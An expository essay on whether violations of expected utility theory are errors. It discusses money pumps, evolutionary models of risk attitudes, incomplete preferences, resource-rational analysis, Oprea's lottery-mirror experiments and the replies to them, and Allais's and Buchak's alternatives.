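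Yudkowsky argues that the comfort people take in certainty is evidence of how human brains work, and not by itself evidence of which strategy is wise. But a player who looks ahead can escape this money pump. They know they will want A after a low roll, so they leave the switch alone and keep their two pence.

With a small change to the game, a player who looks ahead also loses money. Suppose the switch starts at B, and before noon someone offers to lock it there for a penny. The player wants B now but foresees moving the switch to A later, so they pay for the lock, although they could have had B for free by leaving the switch alone. They can avoid this loss only if they can make a plan before noon and stick to it when they no longer like it. Much of the philosophical dispute about money pumps is about whether a rational person may do that.

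### The bird and the bumper

Omohundro argues that such faults survive in people because evolution corrects only the errors that come up. He gives the example of a male bird that attacked its reflection in the shiny bumper of his family's car when he was younger, apparently taking it for a rival. The reflection flew back at the bird instead of fleeing, and the bird kept attacking for hours and returned every day for a month. Selection had never had a chance to remove this habit. If the bird's species had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring and the habit would have died out.

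The explanation is plausible, but the bird is a questionable example of it. Attacking a bumper breaks none of the axioms. If a bird has preferences, this one may have consistently wanted to drive off rivals and wrongly believed it had found one. Omohundro counts the month as wasted because the bird produced no more offspring, but that judges the bird by a biologist's measure of success. People routinely choose to do badly by that measure, for instance when they use contraception. To count as a fault here, a choice has to fail by the chooser's own standards.

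Omohundro also claims that the recorded cases of human irrationality always involve situations that were rare while humans were evolving. That may be true of an 89% chance of a million dollars, but it is harder to believe of choices between a safe option and a risky one, or between a little food now and more later. If the faults were old ones that selection never removed, we might also expect other animals to show them at least as often as people do. Bales points to evidence that many animals come closer than people to satisfying the axioms. This is possibly because a chooser that notices more about its options, and cares about more of what it notices, has more ways to be inconsistent, in which case some human violations may be a by-product of intelligence.

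### Why selection would produce wants

To judge which human traits are leftovers, we need some idea of what selection would favour. The economists Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The manager knows things about daily business that the owner can't, and the owner has to find a way to use that knowledge.

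If the best places to forage stayed the same for thousands of generations, selection could produce an animal that simply went to them. When the places change too quickly for that, the animal has to find them itself. But it can't learn within its own short life how a varied diet affects the number of its descendants. The survival of many generations of its ancestors does reflect that effect, so selection favours an animal with built-in wants, such as a taste for variety, and the freedom to decide how to satisfy them. The wants work as a utility function, and the animal estimates the local probabilities.

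An animal that wanted only offspring would have too few of them to learn reliably which choices produce more. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A gives one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B has these chances reversed. An individual with no built-in preference tries each once, commits to whichever did better, and picks at random if they tie. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and to the worse option, B, with probability 1/3. It can expect 14/9 offspring from the option it commits to, compared with 5/3 for an individual born preferring A, which always chooses A.

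The same approach suggests how selection would shape attitudes to risk. Suppose an individual with resources r can expect f(r) offspring, and each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's. In a large population good and bad luck average out, so a type of individual multiplies at a rate equal to its expected number of offspring. The type that chooses gambles with the highest expected value of f(r) therefore takes over. This type maximises expected utility, with f as its utility function. If each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last, f flattens out and the type that takes over is risk-averse about food.

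So far, the model supports the error view. Selection favours choosers who conform to expected utility theory, and violations may simply remain where selection was weak.

### When everyone shares the risk

Selection can favour something else when luck is not independent. Suppose that individuals reproduce without mates, live for one generation, and have either one offspring or three, with equal chances. If each has its own luck, the population doubles every generation. But suppose the weather decides, so that everybody has one offspring in a bad generation and three in a good one. A bad generation and a good one together then multiply the population by 1 × 3 = 3, which works out at √3, or about 1.73, per generation. Now compare an option that gives every individual 1.8 offspring for sure, on average:

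| What individuals do | Growth over two typical generations | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Take 1 or 3, with independent luck | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 |
| Take 1 or 3, with shared luck | 1 × 3 = 3 | about 1.73 |
| Take 1.8 for sure | 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 | 1.8 |

The sure 1.8 therefore does worse than the gamble when luck is independent and better when luck is shared. Over ten generations, five good and five bad, the shared gamble multiplies the population by 243 and the sure option by about 357. The shared gamble's average over all possible histories is still 1,024, but that average depends heavily on rare runs of luck. Ten good generations in a row, which have a 1 in 1,024 chance, would multiply the population by 59,049.

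For the individual, the first two rows are the same lottery, an even chance of one offspring or three. No utility function defined on an individual's own offspring can rank that lottery both above and below a sure 1.8 offspring.

A population can even grow faster when its members choose at random. Suppose each individual takes the shared gamble with probability 3/8 and the sure 1.8 otherwise. The population then grows by a factor of 1.5 in bad generations and 2.25 in good ones, or about 1.84 per generation, which is better than either option alone. An expected-utility maximiser that cared only about its own results could never rank a mixture of two lotteries above both of them.

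Whether evolved behaviour fits expected utility theory again depends on how we describe the outcomes. Robson and Robalino discuss a model by Philip Curry in which evolution favours the type that maximises the expected ratio of its own offspring to the average number that others have. This is expected utility maximisation if the outcomes include how many offspring others have.

The result also depends on the model. Robatto and Szentes showed that the difference between shared and independent risks disappears if births and deaths happen continuously and their rates don't vary with age. Robson and Samuelson found that the difference generally returns when the rates do vary with age, and that selection then usually, though not always, favours independent risks. Robson and Robalino conclude that theory alone can't settle the matter.

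Oprea and Robalino therefore tested it in an experiment. Subjects stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. They earned money for every box if it missed the stack and nothing if it hit, so stacking 25 gave the highest average earnings. Playing alone, subjects stacked 19.5 on average. They took less risk when one shot decided the result for them and 30 others, both when they chose the height for everyone and when they chose only for themselves. Being careful with other people's money can't explain the caution of subjects who chose only for themselves. In another version, the subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so a shot that was bad for the others tended to be good for the subject, and the extra caution disappeared.

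The effect is statistically significant and in the direction the evolutionary model predicts, but it is small. When subjects chose for everyone, average fitted risk tolerance fell by 0.0118 from 0.738. For someone with average tolerance, that would remove about a fifth of a box from the stack.

These findings weaken the claim that every departure from expected-utility theory is a leftover error, since selection could have produced extra caution about shared risks. They do not justify the Allais choices, where nobody else's prize depends on the ticket. They also do not show that caution about shared risks is reasonable. For a person who does not want many descendants, population growth is no reason to avoid a gamble just because the neighbours face it too.

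Robson and Robalino argue that some other apparent faults are useful. Brains are noisy and can tell apart only so many levels of value, so they work best when they make the finest distinctions among the outcomes that are currently common. When life improves, the scale shifts. In a simulation with nine thresholds, average utility jumped after a lasting improvement and then fell back to its old level. People who soon stop enjoying a pay rise may be showing the effects of a good design for a noisy brain. The model can also make people's patience vary with age, but that doesn't lead to reversed preferences, so it doesn't justify present bias.

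### Must a competent agent maximise expected utility?

If appeals to natural selection can't justify the axioms, the case for calling violations errors has to rest on money pumps. Gustafsson (2022) gives perhaps the most thorough version of that case in *Money-Pump Arguments*. He accepts only pumps whose victims know in advance every offer they will get, and concludes that there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence.

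For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. Someone who thinks an outcome is too terrible to risk at any probability might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of it, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be strange, but the penny buys a reduction in risk, and the person faces no certain loss.

Gustafsson argues against circular preferences with the same money pump as Schwarz, in which the victim pays at the first step and the trading stops. Stopping there matters because someone who has just acted irrationally may have little reason to predict that they will act rationally at later steps. In this pump, the victim never takes a step that is irrational by their own preferences, so that doubt doesn't apply. The loss can also be large, since with enough stages, each worth a penny, the victim would pay more than $1,000,000 at the start.

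Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose you can't rank a Fabergé egg against your long-lost wedding album. If you thought them exactly equal, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it. But you still can't choose with the dollar added, so you have a gap in your preferences instead of a tie. Now suppose you have the egg, and someone offers you the album for it, then offers the egg back for the album plus a dollar. Neither trade gives you something you like less than what you gave up, so you might accept both and end up a dollar down.

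You might equally refuse the second trade, so this pump doesn't force you to lose anything. Gustafsson tries to answer this objection with decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what you can still get. Once you hold the album, you can no longer get the original egg, so accepting the second trade isn't irrational. But making both trades is irrational, and he holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, so that choice must be the first trade. He infers a rule of precaution, under which you should keep the egg rather than move to a position where you might take the egg less a dollar. He then constructs a longer series of offers in which anyone who follows the rule has to pay.

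The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the separability principle, at least as a prediction of what capable agents will do. He proposes that an agent with incomplete preferences never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If you had given up the egg for the album, you would refuse to trade the album for the egg less a dollar. If your definite preferences are transitive and you know what offers are coming, you can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference. A conflict could arise only if every remaining option were worse than one you had turned down, and with foresight you would have avoided that situation.

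*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal proof for a similar rule. At each point, the agent picks any acceptable plan that was not definitely worse than another acceptable plan earlier on. The proof shows that, even under uncertainty, an agent following this rule cannot be forced into a loss. If the agent also reasons backwards from later choices, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

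Gustafsson sees such rules as a failure to ignore sunk costs, and it's fair to ask why an egg that is gone should still influence you. But the objection has less force against a claim about competence, because an agent loses nothing by remembering what it has turned down. People do something similar when they decline to reopen a decision. Gustafsson's other money pumps also assume completeness, so they don't yet apply to an agent that can safely do without that axiom.

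Another reply is that the agent is safe but its preferences will not stay incomplete. *Why Not Subagents* argues that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. Thornley answers that this argument applies only to agents that look at each trade alone and veto any that is worse by one of their several standards. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* makes the related point that an agent following the rule proved safe there acts as though its preferences were complete once it has settled on a plan.

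That may well be true of a single series of choices, but the gap could still show over separate occasions. Someone who takes the egg over the album one week, and the album over the egg plus a dollar the next, does not value the two equally and may not have changed their mind. Expected utility theory could then describe each of that person's plans but not their choices across occasions.

Even a perfect set of money-pump arguments would not be enough to predict that competent agents will maximise expected utility. That prediction also depends on a practical claim, such as that avoiding circular preferences is useful or that people are likely to meet a money pump. Gustafsson says plainly that his argument against circular preferences doesn't aim to show either, and Bales doubts such claims. To exploit your preferences, someone has to know them, want to take advantage and have the right goods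 to offer. A person with perfectly consistent preferences remains open to threats, lies and better-informed traders, so learning about the stock market might protect them better than working on consistency.

Bales also points out that competitive institutions tolerate circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. A company board made up of the three would have circular preferences by majority vote, even though each member's own preferences are consistent, yet boards still make decisions by voting. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the losses are bearable, since companies may have no better way to settle disagreements.

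A repair can also leave the agent worse off by its present standards. Suppose an agent has circular preferences that include preferring C to A. If it breaks the circle by coming to prefer A to C, its later self will pay to get A instead of C, which the present agent regards as paying for the worse option. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation pushes agents somewhat towards expected utility theory, mainly in situations they are likely to meet. This is weaker than Omohundro's prediction, and it makes a capable agent look rather more like an evolved one, since both would be consistent where inconsistency has done them serious harm.

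### People as a counterexample

Omohundro's argument is supposed to apply to almost any agent with goals, including people, so Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tested it against human behaviour. They accept that a machine could come to improve itself, become an expected-utility maximiser and gather resources, since each step might serve whatever goal it began with. They are less sure that this is likely, because people mostly don't do it. The closest human example of a maximiser may be a financial trader, and then only at work. Few people try hard to become more rational. Some avoid it on principle, like the Puritan minister John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan. Others damage their brains with drink or turn down powerful careers. The three argue that people who don't want to improve themselves should count as evidence against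 Omohundro's argument, since he cited people who do as evidence for it.

They also suggest that reluctance to become an expected-utility maximizer can be sensible. An agent that compresses everything it cares about into one utility function may leave something out and then sacrifice it ruthlessly, while people lose only modestly by staying as they are. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they seldom lose money repeatedly to the same obvious trap.

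Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Being clever is mostly a means to other things, and an expected-utility maximiser will give up a means for something it wants more. Someone who prefers an easy life to a powerful career may still be maximising expected utility. Omohundro allows for this when he says that agents follow the drives unless they have an explicit payoff for not doing so.

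People may also fail to improve themselves because they face obstacles that a machine might not. Nobody can read their own brain as a programmer reads code, try out a change on a copy, and put the old version back if it goes wrong. Training oneself to think differently takes months and may not work. On this account, the failure is weak evidence of what people would do if improvement were easy.

That is a fair defence of the mechanism, but it undermines part of the original view, which was that people have the same reason as an ideal agent to correct themselves and lack only the means. If correcting an inconsistency takes enough resources, a person who leaves it alone is making no mistake. The resources required also can't explain every refusal. Changing an answer to the Allais problem takes a moment's thought, and Savage did it with a list of tickets. Allais understood the same argument and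 could have made the same change with little effort, but he thought his first answers were right.

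## The view that people make good use of limited thinking

If correcting an inconsistency takes more effort than it is worth, a sensible person leaves it alone. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon built a theory of choice around such considerations. In the 1950s he argued that a good way of choosing has to suit both a person's surroundings and the limits of their mind, an idea now called bounded rationality.

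Simon's best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose someone wants to win at least $5 and can choose one of seven gambles. The second one they look at pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so they take it and ignore the remaining five. One of those might have been better, but finding out would have taken time.

Simon's idea leaves it unclear how good "good enough" has to be, so almost any sloppy habit could pass as boundedly rational. Later researchers tried to make the idea exact.

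### Putting a price on thought

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best procedure for a decision as the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost]

among all the procedures that a person's brain can run. The first term is the expected utility of whatever the procedure leads the person to choose or believe. The second is the expected cost of running it, meaning the value of what else the person could have done with the same time and attention.

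Suppose a shopper is choosing a phone contract. Comparing every contract on the market finds one worth $100 to them on average, but takes $30 worth of effort. Comparing only the three cheapest finds one worth $90 on average and takes $5 worth of effort. The quick search is better, with a net value of $85 rather than $70. If the contracts were worth ten times as much and the effort stayed the same, the thorough search would be better, with a net value of $970 rather than $895.

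This is still expected utility maximisation, but applied to procedures instead of single choices. For an idealised agent, thinking takes no time or effort, so the second term is zero and the best procedure is any that finds the best option. For a person, the best procedure may sometimes pick an option other than the best one available, and may even produce choices that violate the axioms.

Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved the problem of how to use limited thinking well, leaving people with simple rules they can apply on the spot without working out which rule is best. They also allow that a person's rules can only suit situations the person and their ancestors have had a chance to learn about. A rule that works well in ordinary life may therefore do badly when a choice involves an 89% chance of a million dollars, which brings their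 view closer to the error view than it first appears.

### How many outcomes to imagine

We can use the formula to work out how long to think before acting. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) considers someone who decides by imagining possible outcomes, with more probable outcomes coming to mind proportionally more often. For example, before driving to the airport, you might picture the traffic on one particular morning and choose the bridge or the tunnel based on which would have been faster that day.

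Suppose the bridge is faster 70% of the time. If you knew that, you would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. If you imagine a single morning, you take the bridge with probability 0.7 and the tunnel with probability 0.3, so you are right with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If you imagine three mornings and go with the majority, you take the bridge with probability 0.784 and are right about 61% of the time. With five, you are right about 63% of the time. Most of the improvement over a blind guess comes early, and each further morning adds less.

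Now suppose you face many decisions of this kind, one after another. A right choice wins $1 and a wrong one loses $1. Imagining an outcome takes a second. You don't know how lopsided each decision is, and the better option's chance of being right is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. Vul and colleagues' formula then gives these results:

| Outcomes imagined | Right on average | Hourly winnings if acting takes 5 seconds | Hourly winnings if acting takes 50 seconds |
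|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | $200 | $23.53 |
| 3 | 70% | $180 | $27.17 |
| 5 | 71.4% | $154 | $28.05 |
| 7 | 72.2% | $133 | $28.07 |
| 9 | 72.7% | $117 | $27.73 |

Even someone who knew all the probabilities would be right only 75% of the time. Vul and colleagues find that when acting takes less than about ten times as long as imagining an outcome, it is best to imagine just one outcome and move on to the next decision. If wrong choices carry no penalty, it can be best not to think at all. For example, if each correct choice wins $1 and acting takes one second, blind guessing for 100 seconds wins $50 on average. Adding a second of thought to each decision halves the number of decisions, so even perfect accuracy could win no more than $50.

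The result holds only when another decision is waiting. Someone deciding whether to have an operation gains nothing by deciding quickly, so they should think for longer.

People seem to think more when more is at stake. In one common experiment, subjects repeatedly guess which of two levers will pay. If one lever pays 70% of the time, they should always choose it, but many choose it about 70% of the time, as they would if they imagined one outcome per guess. Vul and colleagues compared 25 such studies and found that subjects came closer to always choosing the better lever when doing so was worth more money (the correlation was 0.61). The studies also differed in other ways, so this result is encouraging for the theory but not decisive.

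A person who imagines only a few outcomes will usually overlook rare ones. Someone who imagines five will miss a 1% chance of disaster about 95% of the time. Yet people often give small probabilities too much weight, as prospect theory describes. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their probability warrants. It suggests that this too may be a rational use of limited time, because extreme outcomes matter most to the decision. That might well be true, but the two versions of the view can together accommodate both neglect of rare events and excessive worry about them.

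### Caution from blurred numbers

Limits on perception can also make a person look risk-averse when they don't dislike risk. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021), the economists Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford model a chooser who wants only to win as much money as possible on average, but whose brain registers sums imprecisely, much as we judge the size of a crowd at a glance.

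Someone who knows that their impressions of sums of money are imprecise should correct for this. If a sum looks unusually large or small, part of the reason is probably error, so the best estimate lies between the impression and the sums they usually see. This correction brings their estimates of large and small sums closer together, so a prize four times as large as another will typically seem less than four times as large.

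In the model, a true ratio of R between two sums typically looks like R^β, where

β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

Here σ² measures how much the sums that the person meets really vary, and ν² measures the blur, both on a logarithmic scale. With no blur, β is 1 and the person sees ratios correctly. Someone choosing between a sure sum C and a chance p of a larger prize X should take the gamble if X looks more than 1/p times as large as C. On average, they therefore switch to the gamble when

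X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

For a coin toss, 1/p is 2. If there is as much blur as real variation, β is 1/2 and the prize has to be four times the sure sum, so the person is equally likely to choose a sure $25 or a toss for $100. Someone whose utility is the square root of the amount of money would be indifferent between the same two options. We couldn't tell from their average choices which of them dislikes risk and which has trouble with numbers. But the one who has trouble with numbers would welcome a calculator, and their choices will vary from one occasion to the next.

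The same imprecision makes people seek risk when they face losses. Losing $100 seems less than twice as bad as losing $50, so they choose a 50% chance of losing $100 over a sure loss of $50.

Blurred sums can't explain every departure from expected utility theory. In the common ratio effect, people switch to the riskier option when both chances of winning shrink in the same proportion. In this model, the choice depends on how the ratio of the prizes compares with the ratio of the chances. Neither ratio changes, so people should not switch. Explaining the switch would require blurred probabilities as well, or some other cause.

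### Lotteries with the risk taken out

If people depart from expected utility theory because lotteries are hard to evaluate, they should make similar choices when something is equally hard to evaluate but involves no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes with money in them. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. Sometimes the set was a lottery, and the subject would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. At other times it was what Oprea calls a mirror, and the subject would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which for this set is $22.50 for certain.

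Any valuation of this mirror other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever the subject's attitude to risk. In the main experiment, 184 subjects recruited online each valued both lotteries and mirrors by choosing between them and a series of increasing plain sums of money.

With the lotteries, Oprea found the usual fourfold pattern. Subjects overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse with losses. The same pattern appeared with the mirrors and was 97% as strong. Loss aversion, the extra weight that people give to losses, was about 80% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries. Subjects who showed these patterns more with mirrors also tended to show them more with lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came from attitudes to risk, subjects should show them with lotteries alone, but only 14% did.

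Describing the sets with 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly. If so, much of what prospect theory describes is a response to complexity and is weak evidence of what people want.

In 2025 Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu published a critical comment, also called *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*. They argued that Oprea's experiment had confused its subjects, 75% of whom got at least one comprehension question wrong. Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada that the median subject among the other 25% valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. He adds that 21% of Oprea's subjects, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, made plainly incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10%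 chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25.

Confusion can lead to careless answers that mimic the fourfold pattern. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, so someone who picks a number at random between $0 and $25 will usually pick one that is too high. For a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50 on average, they will usually pick one that is too low.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the result depends on using the median. Among subjects who made no comprehension errors, the mean valuations of mirrors still showed the pattern, as did about 75% of the individual deviations from the correct value. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also remained. The comprehension questions were meant to train subjects, who could retry until they answered correctly, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half as they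 went along. Oprea also denied claiming that people treat mirrors and lotteries identically.

The reply shows that the critics' measure of confusion was too broad, but careless answers remain a problem. Someone answering at random on an evenly spaced scale from $0 to $25 would err in the direction of the fourfold pattern between 75% and 90% of the time, depending on the set, so carelessness alone could produce a figure of 75%. People who are careless with mirrors would also tend to be careless with lotteries, which would produce a correlation between the two. Oprea could fairly say that carelessness is one way of saving effort, but then the experiment may show only that some people stopped trying, and not that the same shortcuts explain how attentive people choose between lotteries.

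Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran a larger series of experiments, with more than 4,000 subjects, and asked them to choose between options instead of pricing them. They looked at the common ratio effect and at caution over small sums, so they did not retest the fourfold pattern itself. One of their experiments followed Oprea's design closely, with bags of coloured tickets in place of boxes. In its first half, people chose the safe option, or the riskless copy of it, this often:

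| Subjects | With real risk | Without risk |
|---|---|---|
| No comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |
| At least one error | 75% | 58% |

People who cared only about average winnings would choose it 50% of the time. Those who understood the tasks were therefore very cautious when the risk was real and showed no sign of caution when there was no risk. They also showed the common ratio effect when choosing between real lotteries, but not in riskless choices. In another experiment, Bernheim and colleagues asked people to write down what each option could pay, and found that the patterns in riskless choices came mainly from people who thought risk was involved.

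This is strong evidence that the effort of averaging doesn't explain those two patterns, but it doesn't prove that the risky choices were what people really wanted. Bernheim and colleagues found that checking people's understanding missed many bad choices in the riskless tasks, where the researchers could identify them. Such checks may miss even more in the risky tasks.

### Changing procedures instead of choices

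If thinking takes time and effort, a person who wants to make better decisions has a different task from an idealised agent. They should look for procedures that work better in the situations they actually meet, and take into account the effort of learning them. Removing violations of expected-utility theory is useful only so far as it helps them do this.

In the airport example, self-improvement can backfire. If someone whose actions take five seconds trains themselves to imagine nine outcomes per decision instead of one, they will be right more often, 73% of the time instead of 67%, but their winnings will fall from $200 an hour to $117. But someone whose actions take fifty seconds would gain about $4.50 an hour by going from one imagined outcome to seven, so training that cost $45 would pay for itself in about ten hours.

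Expected utility theory doesn't imply that people should calculate expected utilities before every choice. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz treats calculating as one more option with its own drawbacks. If turning left is best, turning left straight away is better than first working out that you should. A musician who tried to calculate the expected utility of each possible next note would ruin the performance. Schwarz concludes that habits, instincts and rules of thumb can be efficient ways of maximising expected utility.

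Schwarz adds that people could make their decisions easier by adjusting what they want. Someone who values sticking to a plan doesn't need to keep reconsidering it, and someone who values obeying orders hardly needs to think at all. He uses this idea to explain a puzzle devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue", which suggests the opposite. Perhaps they simply like bets with known chances, which spares them from working out the unknown ones.

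An idealised agent would also change its goals if doing so served its old ones, and saving thought could be reason enough. But the new goals might persist after they stop being useful. A person who has come to value obedience for its own sake may keep obeying after the orders become foolish, and by their new standards they will be doing nothing wrong.

People can often do better without changing themselves. Bernheim and colleagues distinguish mistakes from improvable choices, which are choices that someone with the same goals and more computing power could improve. A shopper who looks at only three phone contracts may not be making a mistake, given what their time is worth, but a website that compares every contract in a second could still find them a better one.

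### Deciding how to decide

Choosing a good procedure is itself a decision that takes thought. The shopper could spend an hour working out how many contracts to compare, but they would first have to decide whether that was worth an hour, and they would need a procedure for that decision too. If every procedure had to be justified by further thinking, the shopper could never finish deliberating and buy a phone.

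Bhui, Dorst and colleagues conclude in *The roots of rationality* that some part of the decision system has to be inflexible. At some point the person just acts, without having decided that the action is best. The inflexible part may still be a good one if learning or evolution has shaped it. Lieder and Griffiths similarly expect people to rely on "heuristics for choosing heuristics", so they don't expect people to be perfectly resource-rational.

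This answer stops the regress, but it makes the quality of people's thinking depend on their history. Bhui and colleagues point out that people learn well when feedback is prompt, complete and accurate, and badly when it is late or misleading. A cook who oversalts the soup finds out at dinner, while someone who saves too little for retirement may not find out for thirty years, when it is too late to practise. We should therefore trust our habits more in cooking than in choosing a pension, and put any effort at self-improvement into decisions where feedback is poor.

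### Can thinking costs excuse anything?

The main objection to the resource-rational view is that nobody can directly observe how much effort thinking takes, so a theorist can choose the amount afterwards to fit whatever people did. We can say that comparing contracts is very tiresome for the shopper if they take the first one they see, or that they find it easy if they spend a week on it. With enough freedom of this kind, a theorist can describe any choice as the best use of limited thinking. The same difficulty arose with redescribing outcomes, where a theorist could make any behaviour fit expected utility theory by crediting people with suitable desires.

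Lieder and Griffiths try to avoid this by fixing the order of work. A researcher first states the problem that people are solving, then specifies which mental operations they can use and how much time and effort each one takes. The researcher then derives the best procedure and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again, or stops once the assumptions are realistic enough.

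Predictions made this way can be wrong. In some experiments, people watch a screen of moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right, earning points for each correct answer. Researchers can calculate how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn points as fast as possible. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than that, which we would not expect if all their errors came from saving effort.

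The last step still allows researchers to explain away some results. For example, a researcher could explain the dots result by assuming that people dislike being wrong. That would be reasonable if the same dislike, at the same strength, also predicted behaviour in a new experiment. Otherwise, it would only describe the old one. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer their approach as a way of building models, not as a new standard for judging people.

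Experimenters can also vary the effort and rewards involved in a choice and see whether behaviour changes. When Oprea ran the box experiment on students for five times the money, the fourfold pattern and loss aversion became somewhat weaker in mirrors relative to lotteries, but both remained. Experimenters can also ask people how sure they are that they chose well, but Bernheim and colleagues found that people often report low confidence because they doubt their luck, not their judgement.

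The most direct test of this view on the Allais choices is to explain the argument for independence to people, so they don't have to work it out themselves. If the choices are a shortcut, most people should then give them up.

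## The view that people reasonably want more than expected utility allows

Allais thought a sensible person could understand independence and still reject it, so he would not have expected an explanation to change people's minds. If he was right, people sometimes violate expected utility theory without making an error, because they want things the theory leaves out, such as security, freedom from regret or a fair division of luck.

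### Allais's prudent person

Allais gave two reasons for his choices. The first is that a very prudent person values certainty. Only the sure million guarantees them a large sum. In the second choice, where no option is safe, the same person can sensibly choose by average winnings and try for the five million.

The second reason is that the chances in a lottery can complement one another. Eleven tickets that pay a million are worth more when the other 89 also pay a million than when the other 89 pay nothing, because all 100 together guarantee the person a million. Mongin doubts that many people reason like this while choosing, but the idea has the advantage of applying even when no option is certain.

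Allais still required a rational person to rank options, use objective probabilities where they exist, and respect dominance. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings, and a better chance of reaching some. A person can meet all three requirements without maximizing expected utility.

Mongin points out that Allais's two reasons show only that his choices are permissible. Allais sometimes wanted to say that a very prudent person would be irrational to choose as the theory demands. Mongin argues that this stronger claim holds only if the person lives by general rules of conduct that fit Allais's choices and no others. But the weaker conclusion is enough to answer the error view, because a person whose choices are permissible has nothing to correct.

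### Buchak's risk function

The philosopher Lara Buchak turned this kind of prudence into an exact theory. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she describes two people who would both take $50 over a coin toss for $100 or nothing. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. The other would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory has to treat them alike, as people for whom each extra dollar is worth less than the last. That is true of the first person but not of the second, who cares about what Buchak calls a global property of the gamble, such as its minimum or its spread.

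Buchak starts by rewriting the expected utility formula. Arrange the outcomes from worst to best, begin with the utility of the worst, and add each possible improvement multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much:

EU = u(x₁) + P₂[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + P₃[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

Here P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, and so on. This gives the same total as the usual formula. Risk-weighted expected utility replaces each P with r(P), where r is the person's risk function. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If r(p) = p² and the person values every dollar equally, a fair coin toss that pays $100 or nothing is worth 0.25 × $100 = $25 to them.

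This function produces the Allais choices. Give nothing a utility of 0, a million 1 and five million 2:

| Choice | Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Certain million | 1 | 1 |
| First | Risky | 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| Second | Safer | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| Second | Riskier | 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 | 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities takes the risk both times. Buchak's chooser takes the certain million in the first choice and the risk in the second. For this chooser, raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the prize's weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

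Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with weights, but Kahneman and Tversky offered it as a description of what people do. Buchak thinks the weights can be rational. On her account, people have to settle how much they want each outcome, how likely it is, and how much security they will give up for a chance of something better. Expected utility theory allows only one way of making that trade-off, r(p) = p. Buchak leaves it to the person, just as the standard theory lets them prefer tea or coffee. Her theory still respects dominance, because a better chance of a good outcome never makes a gamble worse.

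The theory also makes sense of ordinary caution about small sums. Suppose someone would refuse, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If diminishing utility is the whole explanation, a dollar must lose at least an eleventh of its value with every $210 of extra wealth. At that rate, even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount of utility. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that this person must then also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally also refuses the small bet, since −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, but accepts the large one if the prize is more than $3,000.

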